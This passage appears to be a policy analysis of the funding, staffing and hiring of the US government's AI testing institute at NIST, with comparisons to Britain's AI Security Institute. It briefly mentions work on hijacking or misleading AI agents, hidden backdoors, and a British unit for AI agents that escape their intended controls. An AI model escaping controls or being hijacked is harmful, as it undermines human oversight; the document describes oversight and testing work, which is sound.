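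The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, gave a more political reason for waiting. In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, he supported a higher figure, perhaps higher than the amendments proposed, but did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say who might object. An authorization does not itself provide money, but members who oppose new spending often treat it as a commitment, so a bill with a small figure is easier to pass.

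Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to a limit tied to the vice president's salary. The cap would not apply to the institute's ordinary staff, but it would limit the appointments best suited to recruiting people from AI companies. Obernolte wanted to remove the cap and again said he did not yet know the right number.

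The committee agreed by voice vote to expand the institute's work to include standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. It kept the funding at $20 million.

Even if Congress had passed the bill, it would have done little about the problems that ABC News reported in November 2026. The institute had stopped publishing its research, and the bill would have let the director decide whether to publish evaluations. The institute also had no permanent leader. The bill would have required the secretary to appoint one within three months, but it would not have given that person a fixed term or protection from dismissal. It would have let the director send recommendations straight to White House bodies. A yearly report on the institute's budget and staffing gaps would have gone to the science and commerce committees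 in Congress, which do not decide appropriations.

The bill's protection would also have been temporary. If it became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money.

### More money, with more duties attached

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, includes the $100 million a year that the committee bill lacks and removes the cap on critical technical experts, including the existing limit of 15 for all of NIST. But it would also give the institute 27 duties. The largest would be to license private auditors to check whether AI developers were following their own safety plans and whether those plans were adequate. The institute would review the audits, refer violations to the attorney general and receive reports of serious safety incidents. The $100 million would have to cover this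 work as well as testing.

The draft would also let the institute charge fees to the auditors and AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees could not exceed the institute's costs, but the institute could spend them without a further appropriation. This is the only proposal that would directly protect the budget in a year when Congress provided little or nothing. It would also make the institute partly dependent on the industry it evaluates, although the companies would have to pay whether or not they liked its findings.

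These powers made the draft harder to pass. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override many state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and some in the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A standalone bill for the institute had won unanimous support in committee, but this draft tied the institute to one of the most divisive questions in AI policy.

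None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. The last action listed for H.R. 9363 is the committee vote in June (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Separate Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus to push for AI safety legislation (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, as the 2024 bills did.

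## How much would be enough: the British comparison and cost estimates

People who want more money for the institute often point to Britain, which spends about eight times as much on its own institute. That is good evidence that the US has chosen to spend less, but weak evidence of how much the US institute needs, which depends on the size of its own tasks. Estimating that need requires listing the tasks and pricing them, as IFP did in 2026.

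### What Britain spends

The UK institute is a natural comparison because the two offices do similar work. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, both institutes test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and neither can compel a developer to cooperate. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article from May 2026, calls Britain's institute one of the world's largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind, and lists similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The US institute has much less funding than Britain's, but not necessarily less than most of these.

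Several British funding figures have been published, and they measure different things. The table converts them at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026.

| British sum | In dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | $134 million | The initial commitment in 2023 |
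| £66 million | $88 million | The budget for 2025/26 |
| £60 million | $80 million | The planned budget for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| £120 million | $161 million | Extra money announced in October 2026, with no yearly split |
| £360 million | $482 million | Total government backing, as reported in May 2026 |

The £100 million was a starting sum for the taskforce that became the UK institute, so it is not comparable to one year of American funding. The £360 million distorts the comparison more. It is six times the UK institute's yearly budget, so it must cover several years, but The Star puts it next to the $10 million that the US institute would receive in 2026, which makes the gap look like 48 to 1.

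The yearly figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which then housed the UK institute. The department planned to cut the budget by 9 per cent in 2026/27 and then hold it at £60 million, which it considered enough "to maintain current operations". The UK institute, which calls itself AISI, gives the older figure of £66 million per financial year on its website.

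Even a flat four-year budget gives the UK institute more certainty than its US counterpart, whose allocation Congress has never settled before the year began. But the UK funding isn't guaranteed. DSIT described its figures as a guide, and in 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the department. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models.

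The government then added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the sum on 24 October, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that it was in the Budget four days later. If the Treasury spread the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the UK institute would have a total of £100 million a year, or $134 million. This is only an illustration, because the government did not say when the institute would receive the money.

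AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees is probably too low for the whole organisation. An AISI recruitment page gives the same technical count and describes the institute as "scaling quickly".

### What the ratios can show

In a November 2026 story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press put the US institute's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. That ratio matches the £60 million DSIT planned for 2026/27. Against the previous year's £66 million, the ratio is closer to one-ninth, and if the new money arrives over three years, it will fall to about one-thirteenth. If Congress grants the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027, the US institute will have a third of the planned British budget, or a fifth of that budget with the new money added.

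One-eighth is a fair measure of the funding gap. It compares budgets for a single year, and the two institutes test many of the same models, which cost no less to test in the US. Its main weakness is that both budgets leave out resources the institutes can draw on. AISI's £66 million does not include its priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The US institute has colleagues in NIST's other AI groups, which together have about $45 million a year.

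Adding those groups would bring the American total to about $55 million, or 69 per cent of the $80 million that Britain planned for 2026/27. But most of them do measurement and standards work, which Britain also funds separately. DSIT planned to spend £131 million in 2026/27 on the National Measurement System, which covers all fields of measurement. Britain is also setting up new bodies for AI security. Koopman reported £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their intended controls, which is more than five times the US institute's yearly allocation. Including every related office would soon mean comparing the two governments' entire AI programmes.

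IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on its institute if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does to its own. This looks too high. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and the British government about £1.3 trillion, or $1.7 trillion, so the American budget is roughly four times as large. Four times the British institute's $88 million is about $350 million. IFP's figure would be right only if the American budget were almost ten times the British one, so IFP may have counted only part of British public spending.

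Even a corrected figure would measure how much priority a government gives the work, not how much money the work needs, because an evaluation costs about the same whether a large government or a small one pays for it. IFP remarks that $84 million, its estimate of what the institute should have, would buy a single F-35 fighter jet. This comparison likewise shows that the US could afford the money, but not how many evaluators the institute needs.

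The ratio of budgets also doesn't measure what the money buys. The UK institute's access to Anthropic's models reportedly changed during 2026, while its budget remained eight times the American one. In April it was the only government body outside the US to receive access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was keeping from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Later in the year the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

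### IFP's price for the whole job

IFP estimated how many people each task in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's June 2025 statement would take. It then priced two versions of the institute. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An "equipped" version, at $84 million a year, would carry out all the tasks. The table gives the equipped version's staff costs by workstream.

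| Workstream | Yearly staff cost at full size | What the $26 million version would mostly give up |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Joint work with defence researchers, and hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Work beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Advising intelligence agencies on what to collect, and helping with the threat-sharing centre |
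| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | Adding AI incidents to industry standards, and helping developers protect their technology from theft |

The workstreams account for $52 million of IFP's $84 million estimate. The other $32 million is for leadership and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP says it allowed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which should bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The published figure therefore seems to include more support staff than the stated ratio allows, though IFP describes it as "up to" $84 million, and a difference of this size would not change its argument.

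A more serious problem is that the cost model is not fully independent of the British comparison. IFP interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies, including the UK institute. It then presented $84 million as being on a par with such bodies. Since their staffing had helped to shape the estimate, the match does little to confirm it.

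Some of the model's assumptions lower its estimate and others raise it. IFP kept its figures low for research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack because outsiders can do much of this work, although it thought the institute could use many more people before returns diminished. It also assigned few staff to tests of general ability, because it considers companies already excellent at them. However, the estimate assumes that the institute should do everything in a plan that is not legally binding, and the institute would need fewer staff if it declined the least useful third of its tasks.

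The cost per specialist matters more than any of these choices because the whole model depends on it. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, which gives about $350,000 a year. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, in which salaries, benefits and internal running costs totaled 1.78 times salaries alone.

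This is generous by British standards. The Star reported that staff below the senior leadership at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000, or about $194,000. IFP's average specialist salary is almost exactly that maximum. The UK institute also pays 28.97 per cent of salary into a pension, according to AISI, which brings the cost of its best-paid specialists to about $251,000, excluding offices and equipment. American AI companies pay far more than either government. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too low for senior technical staff and too high for administrators.

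### How many people a budget supports

IFP's ratios can be used to convert any budget into a rough number of people. Each person costs $350,000, plus 10 per cent for other overheads, which makes $385,000. IFP then adds 10 per cent of that $385,000 for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing, or $69,300 in all, for a total of about $454,000 a person.

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | People it would support |
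|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress allowed for FY2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | IFP's estimate of FY2026 funding | 33 |
| $20 million | The House committee's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 57 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for FY2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped version | 185 |

These numbers are calculated estimates rather than counts of actual staff. They include administrators as well as evaluators, and they leave out anyone whose salary another organisation pays. The $15 million row is also too high for FY2026, because it includes Technology Modernization Fund money that had probably all arrived by the end of FY2025.

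For FY2027, NIST asked for an increase of $16.1 million and 34 new posts, or about $474,000 a post. That is close to IFP's figure for the cost per person, although NIST would spend less of the money on staff.

The British figures are harder to reconcile with the model. At $454,000 a person, a budget of $88 million would support about 195 people. If the UK institute had 100 technical staff and one support worker for every six of them, it would employ about 117 people and spend more than $750,000 on each. It may have many more staff than that, and it may spend far more than IFP assumes on computing, contracts and grants. AISI mentions more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. At $750,000 a person, $10 million would support only 13 people and $84 million about 110. An American institute with a similar research programme would probably cost between $454,000 and $750,000 a person.

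The current budget would therefore support about 13 to 22 people. Even with 22, perhaps 19 would be technical staff, and the action plan involves the institute in about sixteen recommendations. Some need only an occasional meeting, but one, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, needs specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry as well as engineers to build and run the tests.

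The institute almost certainly has less than its tasks require. $10 million would be enough only if IFP had overestimated the cost of even its limited version by a factor of 2.6. Whether the institute should get $84 million for the larger version depends on how much of the work the government should do itself.

### The case for more money

IFP argues that developers keep much of what they know about frontier models secret, and that what they do make public circulates among experts instead of reaching the agencies that need it. Officials then have no one to ask how far behind Chinese developers are, or at what point a freely downloadable model would make biological weapons too easy to build. IFP's main example is the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. The White House hurriedly formed a task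 force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

The example supports only part of the argument. A larger team that had been tracking cyber capabilities might well have warned the Treasury earlier. The UK institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so a prepared team can work that quickly. But the missing access depended on decisions by Anthropic and the administration, and more evaluators at NIST would not have changed them.

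At a House hearing in July 2026, Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, gave a narrower reason for giving the institute more resources. He said that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the institute needs resources to bring them in for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His support carries some weight because he speaks for an administration that wanted to shrink NIST as a whole. But a bigger budget mainly pays for more posts and does not raise the legal limits on salaries. The British experience suggests that pay isn't decisive for everyone, since The Star found that many of the UK institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

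ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. OpenAI apparently sees some use in the tests. But like the companies that backed the FY2025 request, it has little to fear from them, and it might prefer a stronger voluntary tester to a regulator. Its request is reasonable evidence that the institute could do more for developers with a larger staff, but it doesn't show how large that staff should be.

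### The case for holding back

The Trump administration has left most of the work of controlling AI to the companies. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. A sensible argument for this approach is that developers know their models best, can test them throughout training and have much more computing power than any government evaluator. Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, can add an outside view at no cost to the taxpayer. IFP accepts a version of this argument when it leaves most general capability testing to industry.

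Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, gave the usual answer in The Star, that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The UK institute's record gives him some support. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, all from companies with their own safety teams. Time's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) noted that the institute's researchers work away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Private evaluators avoid some of those conflicts, but they generally lack the government's classified information about weapons and foreign AI projects. If the administration wants to know whether companies are keeping to the pact, someone has to check, and as of early November it had not said who would.

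Other parts of the government already have much of the AI expertise. Babin, the House Science Committee's chairman, told a hearing in January 2026 that the Department of Energy's laboratories and its Office of Science house some of the country's leading AI experts (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The laboratories also have three of the world's fastest supercomputers. Babin praised NIST's independent evaluations in the same speech and was not arguing against the institute, but his point could justify a small institute that coordinates tests and leaves the laboratories to run them.

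That is probably the right arrangement for nuclear weapons and for much of biology and chemistry, but it would save less than it seems to. IFP already assumes that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security will help build the weapons tests, and its larger version still costs $84 million. If the laboratories took on more, their staff would have to drop other work or Congress would have to fund the extra work through a different budget. Companies would still need one office to deal with, and agencies would still need one place to send their results. Obernolte described the institute at the same hearing as a "critical hub for technical AI expertise within our government".

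Obernolte is the best-known supporter of waiting until the institute's needs are clearer, which is why he withdrew his $100 million amendment. His caution makes sense for the larger figures, because IFP's model omits duties that Congress might add, such as overseeing private auditors, and includes tasks that Congress might drop. But the lowest serious estimate is $26 million, and the administration, which assigned most of the tasks, asked for $27 million, so doubt about whether the right figure is $40 million or $100 million is a poor reason to keep funding at $10 million.

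The most practical objection to a large increase is that the institute might not be able to spend it well. NIST's AI programme left a quarter of its budget uncommitted in FY2025. At IFP's rates, going immediately from $10 million to $84 million would mean expanding from 22 people to 185. An increase to $27 million would add about 37 people, which is much more manageable over one or two years. Britain's experience suggests that further growth is possible over a longer period. The UK institute reached roughly 100 staff about two and a half years after it opened, with a structure that AISI says was designed to let it operate like a start-up inside the government.

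## Employees, detailees and other borrowed staff

The estimate that the institute's budget supports 13 to 22 people leaves out anyone whose salary another organisation pays. Federal offices often borrow staff from other agencies and universities. If the institute relied on such people, it could do more than its budget alone would allow, but their employers could recall them.

### Ways to join the institute

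| Route | Who pays | How long it lasts | Whom the person answers to | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employee | NIST | No end date | The institute | The person resigns or retires, or NIST dismisses them |
| Term employee | NIST | Usually one to four years | The institute | The job ends unless NIST extends it |
| Critical technical expert | NIST, at higher rates | As agreed for each appointment | The institute | The person leaves or moves to another post |
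| Detailee from another agency | The lending agency, which NIST may repay | As the two agencies agree, often a year or less | The institute day to day, but the lending agency remains the employer | The person returns to their old post |
| Assignee from a university or nonprofit | The home institution, NIST or both | Up to two years, with a possible extension to four | The institute day to day | The person returns to the home institution |

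Term jobs suit an agency whose budget may not last and people from industry who want to spend only a few years in government. In a job notice for specialists in offensive hacking, NIST offered an appointment it could extend for up to four years without another competition.

Detailees keep their rank and salary at the agency that lends them. The borrowing agency normally has to reimburse the lender for the salary, because Congress provided that money for the lender's own work. An agency can lend someone free of charge if the work also serves its own purposes. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could argue that testing AI models' hacking skills helps it protect American networks.

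The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, and the two sides negotiate who pays. The act does not cover ordinary companies, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic would have to resign or take leave and then join the institute by another route.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest researcher places and collaborations with nonprofits alongside ordinary federal jobs. One of the institute's teams also takes part in the National Academies' research fellowship programme for federal laboratories.

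### Six small teams in two cities

The institute reports directly to NIST's director. It has six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which the agency last updated on 30 September 2026:

- Agent Security looks for ways to hijack or mislead AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, and writes guidance on securing them.
- Applied Systems studies AI in everyday use, including whether it makes workers more productive, and checks whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended.
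- Chem/Bio tests models' chemical and biological abilities, such as predicting and designing biological molecules.
- Cyber tests how well models find and exploit flaws in software.
- Frontier Assessment tests unreleased models with their developers, compares American and foreign systems, and builds software for running large tests quickly.
- Partnerships manages agreements with companies and universities and works on guidelines and standards.

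These teams share seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan, by NIST's count. NIST describes the teams as small, and they must be, because dividing 13 to 22 people equally would give each team two to four, even with no one assigned to management or administration. One resignation could leave the institute without anyone who knew a subject such as pathogen biology well.

The institute's offices are in Washington and downtown San Francisco, not on NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The San Francisco office lets the institute recruit from the AI companies without asking people to move across the country. But NIST expects staff to work in person, with some exceptions, so most candidates who live elsewhere would have to relocate.

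### How many people worked there

NIST does not publish a headcount for the institute. In April 2024 five people joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, so the leadership alone had at least seven members. By the time Kelly left in February 2025, press reports put the staff at more than two dozen across two offices. The staff therefore probably grew from around ten to around two dozen during 2024. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so the institute made up less than 1 per cent of the agency's staff.

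The figures for 2026 are less reliable. ABC News called the institute "tiny" in November and reported departures, but gave no number. The institute's base budget of $11 million would support 24 people at the cost per person that IFP assumed, or about 15 at the UK institute's cost per person. That makes 15 to 24 a reasonable range for the institute's own payroll, but it is only a calculation. Unfilled posts would lower the number, and money left over from the Technology Modernization Fund could raise it.

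No figure exists for how many of the institute's staff were on loan in any year. The press count from February 2025 can't be used to work it out, because a reporter who writes that an office "employs" two dozen people may be counting everyone who works there, including borrowed staff.

### Pay, shares, citizenship and clearances

Early in 2026, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* advertised a post in San Francisco at $121,785 to $197,200 a year. The upper figure is almost the same as the $195,200 that IFP used for Washington, because the same legal ceiling on pay applies in both cities. Federal pay rates are higher in San Francisco to offset living costs, but the most experienced staff benefit little because they soon reach the ceiling.

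AI companies can offer several times NIST's maximum pay. A $2 million package, of the kind some of the UK institute's staff turned down, would come to $500,000 a year even if spread over four years, two and a half times NIST's maximum. IFP thinks the standard maximum would be enough for many technical staff, but that senior researchers and team leads would need more.

Some people joined the institute despite its low pay. Paul Christiano, who joined its leadership in 2024, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded a nonprofit research centre, according to the Department of Commerce. But hiring a few people with unusual motives or enough savings does not show that the institute could fill several teams this way.

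Federal employees also generally may not work on matters that affect companies in which they hold a significant stake. A recruit from an AI company would therefore usually have to sell their shares in it or stay away from tests of its models, where their inside knowledge would be most useful. NIST's notice for the hacking specialists requires them to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting.

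The institute employs only US citizens, which excludes a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States, including permanent residents. NIST applies the rule to employment, so the institute may still be able to host foreign guest researchers, though they are very unlikely to work on tests that involve national security.

Applicants for the hacking jobs also had to already hold a clearance for top secret and specially restricted intelligence. This saved NIST from waiting for a background investigation, but it limited the field mostly to people from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. Applicants needed a degree with substantial coursework in computing or mathematics, which ruled out skilled self-taught hackers. The notice did not ask for AI experience, presumably because too few people would have met every condition.

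Hiring people without a clearance can mean a long wait. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA is much larger than the institute, and the number does not show how long each person waited. Still, a candidate with an offer from a company has little reason to wait even a few months for a job that pays less. Rep. Sara Jacobs made this argument for the AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill to improve federal hiring of technical experts. Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said that private employers "can hire faster and pay more" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025).

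### Rules that make hiring easier

NIST has used direct-hire authority for at least three of the teams: Cyber, Agent Security and Applied Systems. The government grants this authority for occupations with what NIST called "a severe shortage of candidates". Managers can then choose any qualified applicant without ranking all the applicants or giving preference to veterans. This makes selection faster but does not change the pay ceiling, the citizenship rule or the clearance requirements.

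NIST also has its own pay system, which groups the usual federal grades into a few broad bands and ties raises to performance. Managers can use it to offer strong candidates a higher starting salary, but only up to the ceiling.

The institute can pay more than that in a few ways. IFP suggests using the government's special category for senior scientists, or appointments outside the usual competitive hiring rules. The most generous option is to appoint critical technical experts, whose pay is capped at the vice president's official salary. That was about $290,000 in 2025, almost 50% more than the top of the San Francisco range. But NIST has only 15 places for these experts, and the institute has to compete for those places with fields such as quantum research and semiconductors. The U.S. Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would double the number to 30 and extend the authority from 2027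 to the end of 2035.

Even 15 more well-paid experts would be a large addition to an institute of this size. These positions would probably help it more than a general rise in federal pay, since it needs a small number of people whom companies are very eager to hire.

NIST could also bring in staff through fellowships. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money for NIST, including for large fellowship programmes. These could attract people whom NIST could not afford to hire, though most would stay only for a limited time. If AI companies funded the foundation, that would create a conflict of interest.

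The government has hired more AI staff when it made a concerted effort. Under Biden's AI Talent Surge, agencies had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025, according to Lawfare. But those totals covered the whole government, and the institute was competing for staff with other agencies as well as companies.

By 30 September 2026, none of the institute's six teams was hiring, though months earlier NIST had been using emergency hiring powers to recruit for them. NIST gave no reason for the change. At the time, the new fiscal year was about to begin under a stopgap budget, the institute had no permanent leader, and the 34 posts in the FY2027 request depended on Congress. With no jobs open, the institute would not have benefited from a higher salary limit or faster clearances that autumn.

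### Did the institute depend on borrowed staff?

The institute can avoid several of these obstacles by borrowing staff. A detailee from an intelligence agency is already a federal employee with a clearance. Someone from an Energy Department laboratory might know which steps in building a weapon are hardest, and a university researcher can come without giving up a permanent post. If the lender keeps paying the salary, the institute pays for little more than a desk and a computer.

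A lender can usually ask for borrowed staff back, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the institute would also need them. Agencies that are short of specialists may not lend them at all. An agency with 250 recruits waiting for clearance, for example, has good reason to keep its experienced hackers. A departing expert leaves some work behind, such as test questions and software, but the judgement needed to interpret a doubtful result is much harder to write down.

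Some evidence suggests that the institute borrowed staff. The five leaders who joined in April 2024 were two administration officials, a former OpenAI manager and two academics, from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Four of the five came from employers that could have lent them. But officials can also transfer permanently, and professors can take leave to accept a federal appointment. Neither the Commerce Department nor FedScoop described the terms of their appointments.

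The staffing figures are also consistent with the institute having borrowed staff. If its two dozen people were all among the 67 full-time equivalents in NIST's AI programme in FY2025, it had more than a third of the programme's staff but only about a fifth of its regular budget. Borrowed staff could explain the difference, but so could the extra money from the Technology Modernization Fund or heavier spending on grants and equipment by NIST's other AI groups.

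The institute could probably have afforded its whole staff, since its maximum of $14.3 million for FY2025 was enough for about 31 people at IFP's rates. It also advertised for its own employees to do core testing work. IFP described staff loans from agencies and universities as a stopgap for temporarily expanding the institute, and judged that even combined with paid work for other agencies, they would not be enough for its $26 million version of the institute. IFP's description suggests that the institute did not already depend on borrowed staff.

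The institute probably used some borrowed staff, especially among its early leaders, but there is no evidence that most of its evaluators were on loan or that its testing would have stopped without borrowed staff. It also depended on the knowledge of other agencies, whose specialists could help without joining its staff. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among those it works with on evaluations, and an interagency testing taskforce gave the institute another source of expertise.

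The Senate bill would produce only a partial count of borrowed staff, though a full count would settle much of the question. It would require yearly audits of the temporary fellows whom agencies use to carry out the bill, covering how many there are, who pays them and what they do. The bill defines a fellow as someone who is not a federal employee, so the audits would not cover detailees. Fellows would also have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", the decisions that only officials may make. A visiting researcher could presumably still run a test, but not decide how the government should respond to the result.

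In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three would make up an eighth to a fifth of the institute's staff of 15 to 24. If they stayed on its payroll, the institute would in effect be lending them to the White House.

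## Dismissal threats and the loss of leaders

If the institute had closed in February 2025, its detailees would have returned to their old agencies, but its own employees would have lost their jobs. Most of those employees were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. According to press reports, NIST was preparing that month to dismiss all its probationary staff. It ultimately dismissed far fewer and seems to have spared the institute's evaluators. The institute has had more lasting trouble keeping a director. In the 21 months from February 2025 to early November 2026, it had a permanent director for about three months.

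### Why a new office is exposed

A probationary employee is a federal worker in a trial period, which typically lasts one year and sometimes two. During this period, an agency can usually dismiss the person with a short written notice. Afterwards, it generally has to give detailed reasons, allow time for a reply and defend its decision if the employee appeals. The policy writer Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that probation can also apply to career staff who move between agencies, and sometimes to people promoted to management.

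The reported plan to dismiss all of NIST's probationary employees covered 497 people, or about 15 per cent of a workforce of roughly 3,400. But the institute had more than doubled in size during 2024, so most of its employees had been there for less than a year. Ball wrote that virtually all of the institute's staff were probationary, so the plan would have removed nearly everyone there.

On the first day of Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment policy for the whole government, issued a memo suggesting that agencies consider dismissing probationary workers. The administration wanted to cut the workforce quickly, and these workers were a convenient target whatever their jobs were. Ball considered the threat to AI staff an unintended consequence, while Axios (2025) wrote that the administration was "targeting" the institute. Ball's reading fits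 the reported plan better, since the plan covered every probationary employee at NIST. But the administration had given little sign that it valued the institute, so its officials may not have minded the effect.

### February 2025

Two senior leaders had already left when the threat of dismissals came. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, about a year after her appointment. She had overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

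Kelly's departure is weak evidence that job insecurity was driving people out. She had helped write Biden's executive order on AI while working in the White House (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), so a new president would probably have wanted someone else in the post.

Two days later, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) that the administration had cancelled the institute staff's trips to the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. About 100 countries were due to attend. The administration had also dropped plans to send other officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office. He told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the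 future of AI.

The absence was striking because the Biden administration had announced the institute at the first summit in this series, in Britain in 2023. The institute also missed a chance to meet its foreign counterparts, less than a year after promising in its strategy to bring them together in San Francisco. The effect of this is hard to judge, since technical staff can also work together by video call.

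Reports of dismissals followed on 19 February, as Howard Lutnick was taking over as commerce secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the offices that spend federal money on the semiconductor industry under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted".

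Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious. Its sources said some probationary employees had received verbal notice that day, but officials had not decided how many people would be fired. It reported only that the institute's staff "could" face cuts. Both stories relied on unnamed sources, and neither gave a number of job cuts at the institute.

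### The reaction

Advocacy groups responded within a day. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the plan an "alarming threat". The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense, according to Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). He was right about the savings, because the institute's allocation was less than 1 per cent of NIST's budget. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Meyer that closing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive.

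MacKenzie reported in *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, expected the institute and the semiconductor programme to lose more than half their staff. This forecast, based on press reports, was well below Ball's estimate that virtually everyone at the institute was at risk.

These groups already supported the institute. Ball's support was more surprising, because he had criticised Biden's AI safety policy as far too broad. He thought many people in Washington wrongly associated the institute with efforts to make AI "woke", when most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. He argued that the government needed to know whether AI models could help with such attacks, so if it closed the institute it would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere. He wanted Congress to increase the institute's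 funding.

At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, Lutnick had called NIST an "essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted to set AI standards that the rest of the world would follow. This gave the institute's supporters some reason to hope he would protect it.

### Seventy-three dismissals

On 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 of NIST's probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number reported in February. Of these, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

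That leaves 31 people from the rest of NIST. No published count shows how many of them, if any, worked at the institute. Since the institute's main work is technical, it probably lost no evaluators, although it could have lost someone in administration or policy. Ball wrote that month that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". The institute therefore probably lost no one, or almost no one, to the dismissals.

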